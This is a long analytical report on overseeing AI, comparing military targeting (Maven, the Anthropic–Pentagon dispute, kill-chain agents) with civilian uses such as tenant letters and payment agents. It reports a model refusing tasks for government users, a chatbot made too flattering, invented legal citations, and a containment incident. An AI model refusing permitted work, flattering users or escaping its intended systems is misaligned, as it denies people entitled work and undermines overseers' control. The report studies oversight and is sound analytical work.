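In civilian use, the response to harm normally starts with a complaint. In the example of the letters that understate tenants' notice period, a tenant who spots the error can complain to the landlord, whose staff correct the letter. Finding the cause requires the exact request, the model's version and settings, and any documents the software gave the model. Running the same request again may not reproduce the error, because a model's answers vary and the provider may have changed the model since. Providers often delete business customers' records after about 30 days.

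The pattern is easy to miss even if tenants complain. If one in 50 of the tenants affected by the 5,000 errors in a million letters complained, there would be 100 complaints. If 200 landlords' offices had sent the letters, most offices would receive one complaint or none. Only the provider could connect the complaints, and nobody is required to report them to the provider.

Laws on incident reporting cover more serious harm:

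| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline for a first report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the gravest disruption | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| **EU AI Act, models with systemic risk** | Serious incidents and possible fixes | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Enforceable since August 2026 |
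| **California's frontier AI law** | "Critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by loss of control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |

New York has a similar law, with a 72-hour deadline, that is due to take effect in January 2027.

The wrong notice period would probably not qualify under any of these rules. California's frontier law also would not normally cover the death of one teenager after months of conversations with a chatbot, because it is mostly about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. In the EU, the maker of a model with systemic risk might have to report the same death if the model had led to it, even indirectly. But the company would first have to learn of the death and recognise its model as a cause.

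These reports go to officials, and the public may see little of them. California exempts them from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries. Volunteers run the public AI Incident Database, but they rely heavily on press coverage, so they rarely hear about harm that journalists haven't reported.

People harmed by general-purpose AI can reach a court much more easily than a family in Minab can. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced fare after he had travelled. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$800. He needed little evidence beyond a screenshot of the chat.

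It's harder to establish what went wrong when the company holds the evidence. A bereaved parent may find their child's conversations with an AI system on a phone, but can't see what the provider's filters flagged, what its testers had warned about or how often the same thing had happened to others. American courts can order a company to hand over such records, but cases often settle before the public sees them. Under Europe's new product liability rules, a court can presume a product was defective if the company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose.

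It is also harder to establish that a chatbot caused harm than that a missile did. A missile leaves a crater and fragments marked with the maker's name. When someone dies by suicide, a chatbot may be one influence alongside an illness, a family quarrel and trouble at school, and nobody can test what would have happened without it. People also don't complain about harm they never notice, such as a pupil's slow loss of skill.

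When a provider corrects a fault, people who never complained benefit too. But business customers who have set their software to keep using an older version of the model may still have the fault for months. A correction can also cause new errors, so someone has to test it on more than the case that prompted it.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described a common way of misplacing blame. When a highly automated system causes harm, Elish argues, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

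One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had left them little chance to practise, and they stalled the aircraft. An account that covers only the pilots' errors leaves out the design that put them in that position.

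The law can place criminal blame on a system's human operator alone, even when the company that deployed the system was also at fault. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before impact but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a television programme on a phone. Federal accident investigators blamed her inattention and also faulted Uber's safety culture and poor supervision of drivers. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment.

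Suppose an officer approves a list of targets that includes coordinates labeled "naval base", and the note about a school is in a database the officer can't open. Punishing the officer would not fix the database. If the officer dismissed a warning that the entry was years old, the officer deserves some blame, but any superior who ordered the staff to ignore such warnings deserves more.

In practice, the military often makes the opposite mistake and holds nobody responsible for the harm. An investigation that blames an approving officer may lead to the superiors who set the pace and cut the staff. When an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges.

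An employee who signs off AI output has less protection. Many employers' policies make staff responsible for checking what an AI system writes, and the provider's terms may put the same duty on the customer. A clerk who must approve 300 letters in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, including the time to look up the law. If a wrong letter goes out, it carries the clerk's name, but not the names of the manager who set the quota or the engineers who built the model.

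Sometimes the person who signed does deserve the blame. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had a professional duty to check the cases, which would have taken about an hour, and they stood by them even after the other side said it couldn't find them. Unlike the clerk, they had the time, the means and the authority to catch the error, and an investigator can establish all three from records of workload and access.

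### Learning from the error

AI companies are better than armed forces at correcting a fault they know about. In May 2025, about a week after releasing an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI published an account of its mistake. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because its measurements and trial users' reactions looked good. It then began testing for flattery before launches. The account was voluntary and OpenAI chose what to include, but outsiders did get an explanation, whereas the families still have no official one nine months after Minab.

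Harm from a military strike is easier to discover than harm from general-purpose AI, at least when outsiders can reach the site or see it from above. Journalists identified the main cause of the Minab strike within two weeks, using information from officials, satellite images and video. Harm from the tenants' letters can't be photographed. Knowing the cause doesn't guarantee a remedy, though. Palantir changed its software while the Pentagon was still withholding the report, but a software feature doesn't replace the nine people Central Command's civilian-harm team lacks.

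Both settings also lose the small warnings that come before a serious failure. In aviation, by contrast, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation are usually spared a penalty. At Minab, an analyst noticed the walls nearly seven years before the strike, but the note never reached the people choosing targets. Similarly, if a housing officer corrects the notice period and moves on to the next letter, the provider doesn't learn of the error.

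## General-purpose models used inside targeting

The Maven software that American staff used in the war with Iran reportedly contained Claude, from the same family of models that office workers use to draft letters. Weapons targeting and general-purpose AI therefore overlap. Differences between them that come from the technology should disappear inside Maven, while those that come from the setting, such as military law and orders, should remain.

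### What the language model does in Maven

Maven's older parts recognise objects in images. A language model works mainly with text, so it can search reports, summarise intercepted messages and answer an officer's questions in ordinary English. Palantir, which makes Maven, showed how this might work in a 2023 sales demonstration video for a related product. In the demonstration, a user asks a chatbot how to deal with an enemy tank, receives three options for attacking it and sends them up the chain of command.

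According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms.

The details of Claude's use in targeting come from anonymous sources, who told The Washington Post in March that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Their account describes the combined system, so it doesn't show whether Claude proposed targets itself or mostly summarised and sorted what analysts and other software had found.

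The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That statement leaves out what evidence those people see and how long they have to check it. On this evidence, Maven is a decision-support system built partly on general-purpose AI. There is no public evidence that a language model has launched an attack by itself.

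### Two limits and "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the military used the model.

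In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous lethal warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible.

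On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

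Amodei replied publicly that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the demand. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either of the prohibited uses. The dispute was therefore mostly about who could rule those uses out.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to switch. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to the military. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces.

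The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during an operation. He also wrote that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration, he stated that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

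If Michael's account is right, it is the Pentagon's best argument, because an officer facing incoming missiles has no time to call a company. But the officer would have needed to call only about a use the contract prohibited. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

### Two courts and two statutes

The government had used two procurement laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged them in separate courts. The law at issue in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August the court ruled that Anthropic didn't fit that definition, and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy and denied it a fair hearing.

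Much of that ruling concerned what a supplier can do after delivering a model. The Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems. To change the model's behaviour, the company must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the formal designation, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

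Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority applied a definition that refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. It held that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt whether Claude would perform as needed. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

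The two courts described the evidence about Claude's use in an overseas operation very differently. The D.C. Circuit referred to a dispute over whether the contract barred that use. The California court said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented on the use to a software supplier, that the record didn't show what the concern was, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection. Michael's own memorandum described the use as clearly permitted.

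The California court looked for a way to interfere with the model from outside and found none, while the appeals court was concerned about refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model before delivery. An officer who needs an answer has reason to worry about those refusals. But every language model sometimes refuses or gives a wrong answer unexpectedly, so changing suppliers doesn't remove the problem.

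The Pentagon went ahead with the change. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a rapid move to other companies' models, some tuned for military use. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

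The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to hear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

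### Who sets the rules

The government's position rests on the idea that a state, not its suppliers, must decide how it fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that "operational control" belongs to the president and the department, according to Fox News. This argument is strong because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and an army can't plan a campaign around terms that a company may change.

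But an "any lawful use" clause leaves out most oversight rules. No treaty requires human control of autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can amend Directive 3000.09 or waive its senior reviews. In practice, the clause lets the Pentagon set its own rules except where Congress has legislated.

Anthropic's contract was a poor substitute for a law. The company could not detect a breach, and the two parties could have removed the limits in private at any time. Anthropic's bargaining power depended on the Pentagon having no other supplier, but the military also works closely with OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

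Even the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own supplier. So a company can refuse to sell its model for a use it considers unsafe, but it can't prevent that use if a competitor will sell. It can still share what it knows about how the model fails, which Amodei gave as the reason for both limits. A legislature could require suppliers to disclose that evidence and then decide which uses to allow. The Senate committee's draft rules on supervising autonomous weapons would be a step toward this.

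### When an officer still signs every strike

Anthropic's limit applied to lethal warfare without a human decision. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that the human decision can lose its value much earlier, even if an officer approves every attack. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. She is concerned about data fusion, which combines images, intercepted messages and other reports into one picture of the battlefield.

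Programmers must specify in advance what older fusion software should look for. An agent built on a language model could start from a commander's remark that one of several lorries may be carrying a hostage. It could decide which sensors to use and work out that a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera's estimate of 38 mph belong to the same vehicle. It could also draw on its records of similar vehicles and choose when to consult a person. Davidovic calls these abilities initiative, interpretation, goal-orientedness and dynamic memory.

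She doesn't claim that armies already depend on such agents. For example, she has found no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management platform, is built around one. But in his January strategy, Hegseth promised agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon's innovation unit also offered $100 million in prizes for software that would let commanders direct groups of uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

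Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human judgement is real only if it helps to explain, in ordinary terms, why a strike happened.
2. The main explanations are the commander's intentions and the data about possible targets and weapons.
3. A fusion agent interprets both, because it selects the data and turns the commander's goal into smaller goals of its own.
4. The person who approves the strike therefore no longer explains it in any way that matters.

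The third step needs more support, because commanders have always relied on evidence that other people selected. In The Cove's example, the commander had never met the intelligence cell that spent sixteen hours on the target. A commander can, however, ask an analyst why a report is missing, and the analyst can be punished for hiding it. An agent can also give an explanation, but that explanation may not describe how it selected the evidence.

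The fourth step goes too far. A fusion agent might be the reason a force attacked the warehouse of shells and not a nearby bridge. But if planners had compared the expected deaths themselves, the agent would not be the reason the force used a small bomb at three in the morning. Human judgement would explain less of the strike than before, but still some of it.

Davidovic then considers three safeguards that a critic might propose. The first is human judgement during development and testing, before the agent is deployed. She replies that the agent keeps changing its plans as circumstances and its memory change, so the intentions of its developers and commanders soon stop explaining what it does. This is a good objection to an agent that acts on notes it has written in the days since testers approved it.

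Engineers can remove part of that difficulty. The model itself doesn't change after delivery, as the California court found for Claude. The notes are in the surrounding software, so engineers can erase them before each mission. They can also restrict which sensors and programs the agent may use. Test results would then be a better guide to how the agent behaves in the field, although the agent would be less useful. Ordinary software can also hold back every target until a named officer has signed, without a language model interpreting that rule. Davidovic suggests that a language model would have to interpret even coded rules about when to consult a person, but her own recommendations include components that no language model interprets.

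The second safeguard is live monitoring. Davidovic argues that nobody could follow so many decisions at that speed, and that any monitor would have to be another AI system that does its own interpreting. In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, the testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which supports her argument.

People could still check a sample. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 targets a day and staff rebuild the evidence for 20 of them by hand, at sixteen hours each. That takes 40 people working eight-hour days. If the agent has misread the evidence for 5% of its targets, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of those errors on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. That would be soon enough for a target list prepared months before a war. During a campaign, the force might already have struck hundreds of targets on the list, including some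 for which the agent had misread the evidence.

The third safeguard is the final signature. Davidovic compares the officer who signs with a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the police's omission explains the mistake. The comparison is persuasive and suggests a remedy. Many legal systems require the authorities to hand over evidence that helps the accused, and a defence lawyer looks for what is missing. A military could give one officer the original images and the job of arguing against each target, though that officer would need far more than twenty seconds for each one.

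People can also approve a bad target without an AI agent. At Minab, a wrong database entry and reportedly ignored warnings are enough to explain how officers approved a strike on a school. An agent that summarised the file could make such a mistake more likely by leaving out the warnings, or less likely by putting them first. Davidovic offers no experiment to show which effect to expect.

Davidovic makes a good case that none of the three safeguards is enough by itself for an agent with a wide remit. She doesn't show that they fail in combination, or for an agent with limited tools and no lasting memory. She also rejects a ban as unrealistic because the agents are already here. That is a weak reason, since many armies had stocks of anti-personnel mines when states agreed to ban them in 1997. A stronger objection is that inspectors can't easily tell what software an army is running, whereas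 they can count mines. Davidovic is more convincing when she advises governments to rely less on human judgement as the main safeguard, develop new kinds of testing, and limit how far a person's judgement may be from the strike.

### Control of targeting, or review of the software

In *The End of the Loop*, Jason DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues for keeping human control as the standard but dropping the talk of loops. He uses the example of a car whose cruise control adjusts to the traffic ahead. The same driver in the same car is in the loop if the process is defined as driving the car, but on the loop if it is defined as keeping a safe distance. He adds that talk of loops draws attention away from decisions made earlier.

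DiNapoli proposes "meaningful human control" only for developing, selecting and engaging targets, although the article's subtitle refers to the Defense Department's AI in general. His proposal still goes further than Directive 3000.09 because it includes developing targets. He thinks the department already applies such a standard, but in scattered rules.

DiNapoli would establish control by various means at different stages, but Davidovic doubts that an early judgement still counts once an agent has reinterpreted it. Which of them is right probably depends on the software. The choices that designers, testers and commanders make can together provide real control over a program that only labels vehicles in photographs, but much less over an agent that decides for itself what evidence to collect, unless somebody restricts it.

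Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande proposed at CSIS to extend the directive to the software that directs weapons, but they also want software to quickly reduce the number of people needed for a strike. In Ukraine, a strike with one small attack drone can require three to six people. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", they write, because Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in combat.

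Their wording leaves unclear what the directive would cover. Their definition excludes a program that only recommends targets, but they also say the directive would then cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". That would include Davidovic's fusion agent and perhaps a program that schedules fuel deliveries to an airfield. Senior officials could not review all of these as weapons.

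A review would also go out of date quickly. According to CSIS, the Pentagon made Maven a formal long-term programme in March 2026, the same month it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A weapons review that month would have tested Maven with a language model that the Pentagon was about to remove. Treating the software as a weapon therefore helps only if replacing the model triggers new tests.

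### A fixed task or an open-ended one

Some of the contrasts between targeting and civilian AI still hold in Maven. Its users are trained staff under orders, the law of war applies, and the people on the target list have no right of reply. But military use doesn't make an open-ended agent's task known in advance. Engineers can't test the agent for everything a general might ask, just as they can't test one for everything a bank's staff might ask.

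The same model can be on either side of this line. If a force uses it only to translate intercepted messages, linguists can translate a thousand of them independently and count the model's errors. If a commander asks it to find a hostage, nobody can list beforehand the evidence it should consult or the mistakes it might make. Civilian uses divide the same way. A hospital can test how well a model picks out urgent brain scans, but a company can't run an equivalent test on an agent that handles all its purchasing.

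Whether a task is fixed or open-ended is therefore a better guide to choosing a form of oversight than whether it is military or civilian. People can test a system beforehand on a fixed task and recognise a bad result. If the task is open-ended, they have to narrow what the system may do or arrange independent checks of its work.

A fixed task can still be unacceptable. Lavender's reported task of ranking suspected militants was narrow, but the harm depended on commanders' choices about how to use it. A regulator who considered only whether the task was fixed might treat that ranking the same way as credit scoring. Whether a use is military or civilian still determines whom the law protects, what harm it permits and where victims can complain.

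A system with one fixed task can also take on others without anyone buying a new system. For example, an engineer might let a translation tool remember past messages, request drone flights and add names to a target list. Each addition may be a small software change, so the people responsible for oversight need to hear about new tools and permissions as well as new models.

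## Which military practices carry over to civilian rules

A clerk who signs a letter and a commander who signs a strike order are both humans in the loop, but their employers may require the signature for different reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require such a person. The three are American law professors who say they disagree about how good people and machines are at making decisions.

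| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrective** | Catch errors and bias, or fit a result to the case | A doctor overrides a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient's religion forbids them |
| **Resilience** | Take over or shut down when the system fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive |
| **Justificatory** | Give reasons | A parole officer explains to a prisoner why release was refused |
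| **Dignitary** | Show respect for the person affected | A judge sentences a defendant, even if a program could predict reoffending better |
| **Accountability** | Answer for the result | A doctor stays responsible for a diagnosis that software suggested |
| **Stand-in** | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | An official ticks a box on every case |
| **Friction** | Slow the system down | A trader has to approve each automated trade |
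| **Warm body** | Keep a job | A driver stays in the cab of a self-driving lorry |
| **Interface** | Help other people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's figures and explains the answer |

These roles require different abilities. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a refusal must understand it but needn't be able to reverse it. A person whose only job is to take the blame needs neither ability. The experiments on automation bias test only the corrective role, so a reviewer who catches few errors may still be worth having for applicants to talk to. But the employer should train that reviewer to explain decisions and shouldn't count on them to catch mistakes.

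### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up the best-known list for air traffic control. On his list, machines were better at routine, repetitive work and people were better at improvising.

Such lists are partly true, which makes the trap easy to fall into. A regulator sees that an algorithm handles unusual cases badly and adds a person because people are flexible. But the person and the machine together form a new system with its own faults. The machine may work too fast for the person to use that flexibility, or the person may lose the skill they were added for.

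One of their examples is military. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let one steering station take control from another without the crew noticing. The screen did show which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong one. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, though he eventually pleaded guilty only to dereliction of duty. It also committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the system to its destroyers. (After surveying crews, it decided to replace the touchscreen controls with physical wheels and throttles.)

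The USS John S. McCain had a trained crew, a chain of command and a captain who could switch off the automation, but the crew still lost track of who was steering the ship. A civilian regulator could require all three safeguards and still end up with a system in which nobody knows who is in control.

### Forty-one policies and their flaws

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies. They take three approaches: restricting decisions made solely by a machine, stressing that officials are free to disagree with it, or requiring that human input be "meaningful". Green found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Agencies and vendors can then shift responsibility to the human overseer.

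In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they received warnings about its limits and could reject the score. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača later tested similar warnings in an experiment and found that they had limited effects.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could then adopt the algorithm only if the public reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process. For example, a city that wants software to flag benefit fraud could give its staff 200 old cases, including 20 false accusations, and count how many of the 20 they catch. If they catch five, the city can't present their review as a safeguard.

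Other researchers think human oversight can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four: the overseer must have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job, and intentions that fit the role. On this view, Green's evidence may show only that agencies rarely provide these conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as one layer of safety among several, which may be spread over many people and organisations.

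Both replies are reasonable, but neither answers Green's second objection. If a policy requires a human without requiring the four conditions, an agency can comply with little effort and still claim to have a safeguard. Green's own proposal has a different weakness because he designed it for governments, and a city council that can vote on fraud software has no such control over what its residents ask a chatbot at home.

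### Nine practices compared

For each practice, the table shows whether the conditions that make it work in targeting exist in the civilian use or could be supplied there. This is the test from the start of this report.

| Practice | Supporting conditions | Do they hold for general-purpose AI? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named responsibility** | The named person can change the outcome | Yes for senior staff at providers and deployers; rarely for a clerk with a quota | Carries over for people with that power |
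| **Training before use** | A known task, and an employer who can insist | At work, for fixed tasks; not at home | Carries over at work; safe defaults must replace it at home |
| **Realistic testing** | Testers know the task and can imitate real conditions | For fixed tasks; only in part for open-ended ones | Carries over for fixed tasks; otherwise needs rebuilding |
| **Senior review before release** | Reviewers can refuse, and someone controls later use | Not without new law | Needs rebuilding |
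| **Limits on where and how long a system may act** | Something enforces the limits, and the effects stay inside them | Yes for agents that work through accounts and permissions; hardly for advice | Carries over for agents |
| **Per-action approval** | Few, separate acts that can wait, and a reviewer able to check them | Yes for an agent's irreversible acts; no for most outputs | Carries over for those acts; misleads as a general rule |
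| **Flexible judgement standard** | Definite legal tests, and someone to enforce them | In some professions; not for general use | Misleads by itself |
| **Power to halt** | Someone notices in time, and stopping is safer than going on | Often for hosted models; not once people have downloaded the weights | Carries over for hosted models, with a fallback for those who depend on them |
| **Bans on some uses** | People can recognise the use and detect breaches | For organisations; much less for private users | Carries over for organisations |

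Several verdicts are split because the same model can be used in a hospital, in a bank's payment system and on a teenager's phone. Bans, for example, are easier to enforce in some settings than in others. France bars automated decisions in its courts, according to Crootof and colleagues, and a lawyer who suspected a breach could raise it on appeal. But a ban on asking a chatbot for legal advice at home would be almost impossible to enforce without reading everyone's conversations.

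Civilian rules can easily copy the military practice of naming a responsible person badly. A commentary in FedScoop points out that a reviewer can satisfy a human-in-the-loop rule while lacking the information, time or institutional support to challenge the system. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, suggests a better model. He would take military law's distinction between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing and apply it to the engineers who design a system and the officials who buy it. A hospital could do the same, so that a manager who bought a scan-reading tool without looking at its error rates would be more accountable than the doctor who trusted it.

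### Limits and approval for an agent's irreversible acts

The practice that carries over best combines two rows of the table. Someone sets limits within which a software agent may act alone, and a person approves irreversible acts outside them. Soldiers set such limits when they restrict a radar-hunting munition to a particular area, time and type of target.

Suppose a housing association lets an AI agent pay about 400 supplier invoices a week. The agent may pay only companies on a list, to bank details that haven't changed, up to £2,000 per invoice, £5,000 per supplier and £60,000 in total each week. The permission expires on Friday evening. The bank's ordinary software enforces these limits, so it doesn't matter how the agent interprets them. If 388 invoices fall within the limits, a finance officer has 12 left to approve. At ten minutes each, that takes two hours, compared with about 67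 hours to check all 400.

The weekly cap per supplier stops an agent, or a fraudster who has fooled it, from splitting one large payment into several small ones. If a £9,000 bill were split into instalments of £1,800, each would pass the £2,000 limit, but the software would apply the weekly cap and block the third. The total cap matters more because it holds when nobody is watching. If everything else failed, the association could lose £60,000 in a week, which would hurt but probably not ruin it.

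Santoro's argument against last-minute human overrides in combat supports borrowing the approval step from targeting for use in an accounts office, where it may work better than it does in war. He thinks such overrides are least reliable where the stakes are highest, because the operator is under extreme time pressure and has no more information than the system. In lower-stakes settings, he writes, people can see errors, revisit decisions and tolerate delay. The finance officer can wait until after lunch and ring the supplier to learn something the agent doesn't know.

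The officer can only say yes or no. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, call this "trivial monitoring", because the person can stop the process but not otherwise influence it. Their example is a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject. Choosing from several routes would be an "endpoint action". In "involved interaction", the driver might say only that they want to visit a sibling, and the planner would ask when they are going and who is coming along, then perhaps suggest the train. They prefer involved interaction, which lets people bring more of their own judgement to the result, though it also makes responsibility harder to assign. The power to stop is most of what the officer needs for a payment, but if the same agent were planning a year of repairs, a yes-or-no decision at the end would come far too late.

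The human reviewer is the weak point, as Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent showed. Twelve payments a week with the original invoices attached should be easier to judge than a stream of commands, but we can't tell from that experiment how much easier. The limits therefore have to provide most of the protection.

European payment law already uses the same combination. Since 2019, under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, people have generally had to confirm an online payment with two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone, and the confirmation is valid only for that amount and that payee. Banks may skip this for payments of up to €30, until the payments add up to more than €100 or there have been five in a row. They may also skip it for payees the customer has listed as trusted. Fraudsters still get around the rule by talking people into confirming payments. Agents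 create another way around it, because a user might give an agent both the password and access to the phone. The law would then need to make sure that a person receives the request to confirm.

The American bills on advanced AI contain little like this. The nearest proposal is for containment, which means keeping a model inside the systems where its developer intends it to run. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add it to the FRONTIER Act after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Containment would limit where a model may act, but an agent permitted to use a bank account could still empty the account.

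### Senior review without a commander

The American directive lets certain officials refuse a weapon. A chatbot provider has no such officials above it, and its customers, unlike soldiers, are not under orders. A law could still give a reviewer the power to refuse a system's release, and could require someone to monitor what happens afterward.

Reviewing models is manageable because the workload grows with the number of models, not the number of messages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed scheme, counts roughly five frontier AI companies. If each released six major models a year and ten people spent six weeks reviewing each model, the reviews would take about 40 full-time staff. Reviewing every ChatGPT message would take millions of staff.

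Forty suitable people may still be hard to find. The Institute warns that a review requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, has the capacity to carry it out. An understaffed office could delay every release or approve them all without proper review.

Congress worked on versions of this idea in 2026. In June, members circulated the Great American AI Act, a draft that would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the core of that draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks later, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements: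 published descriptions of models, plans for managing risk, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor.

The FRONTIER Act's main requirements would reveal more information about advanced models, but they don't include approval before release, which is the core of senior review. The independent audits may still be valuable, because a regulator needs accurate information to decide when to refuse approval. Boeing employees misled the Federal Aviation Administration about the 737 Max's flight-control software before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency had the power to withhold approval, but it didn't have accurate information about the software. As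 a result, the pilots' training materials didn't explain the software adequately. Auditors who run their own tests rely less on the company to tell them the truth.

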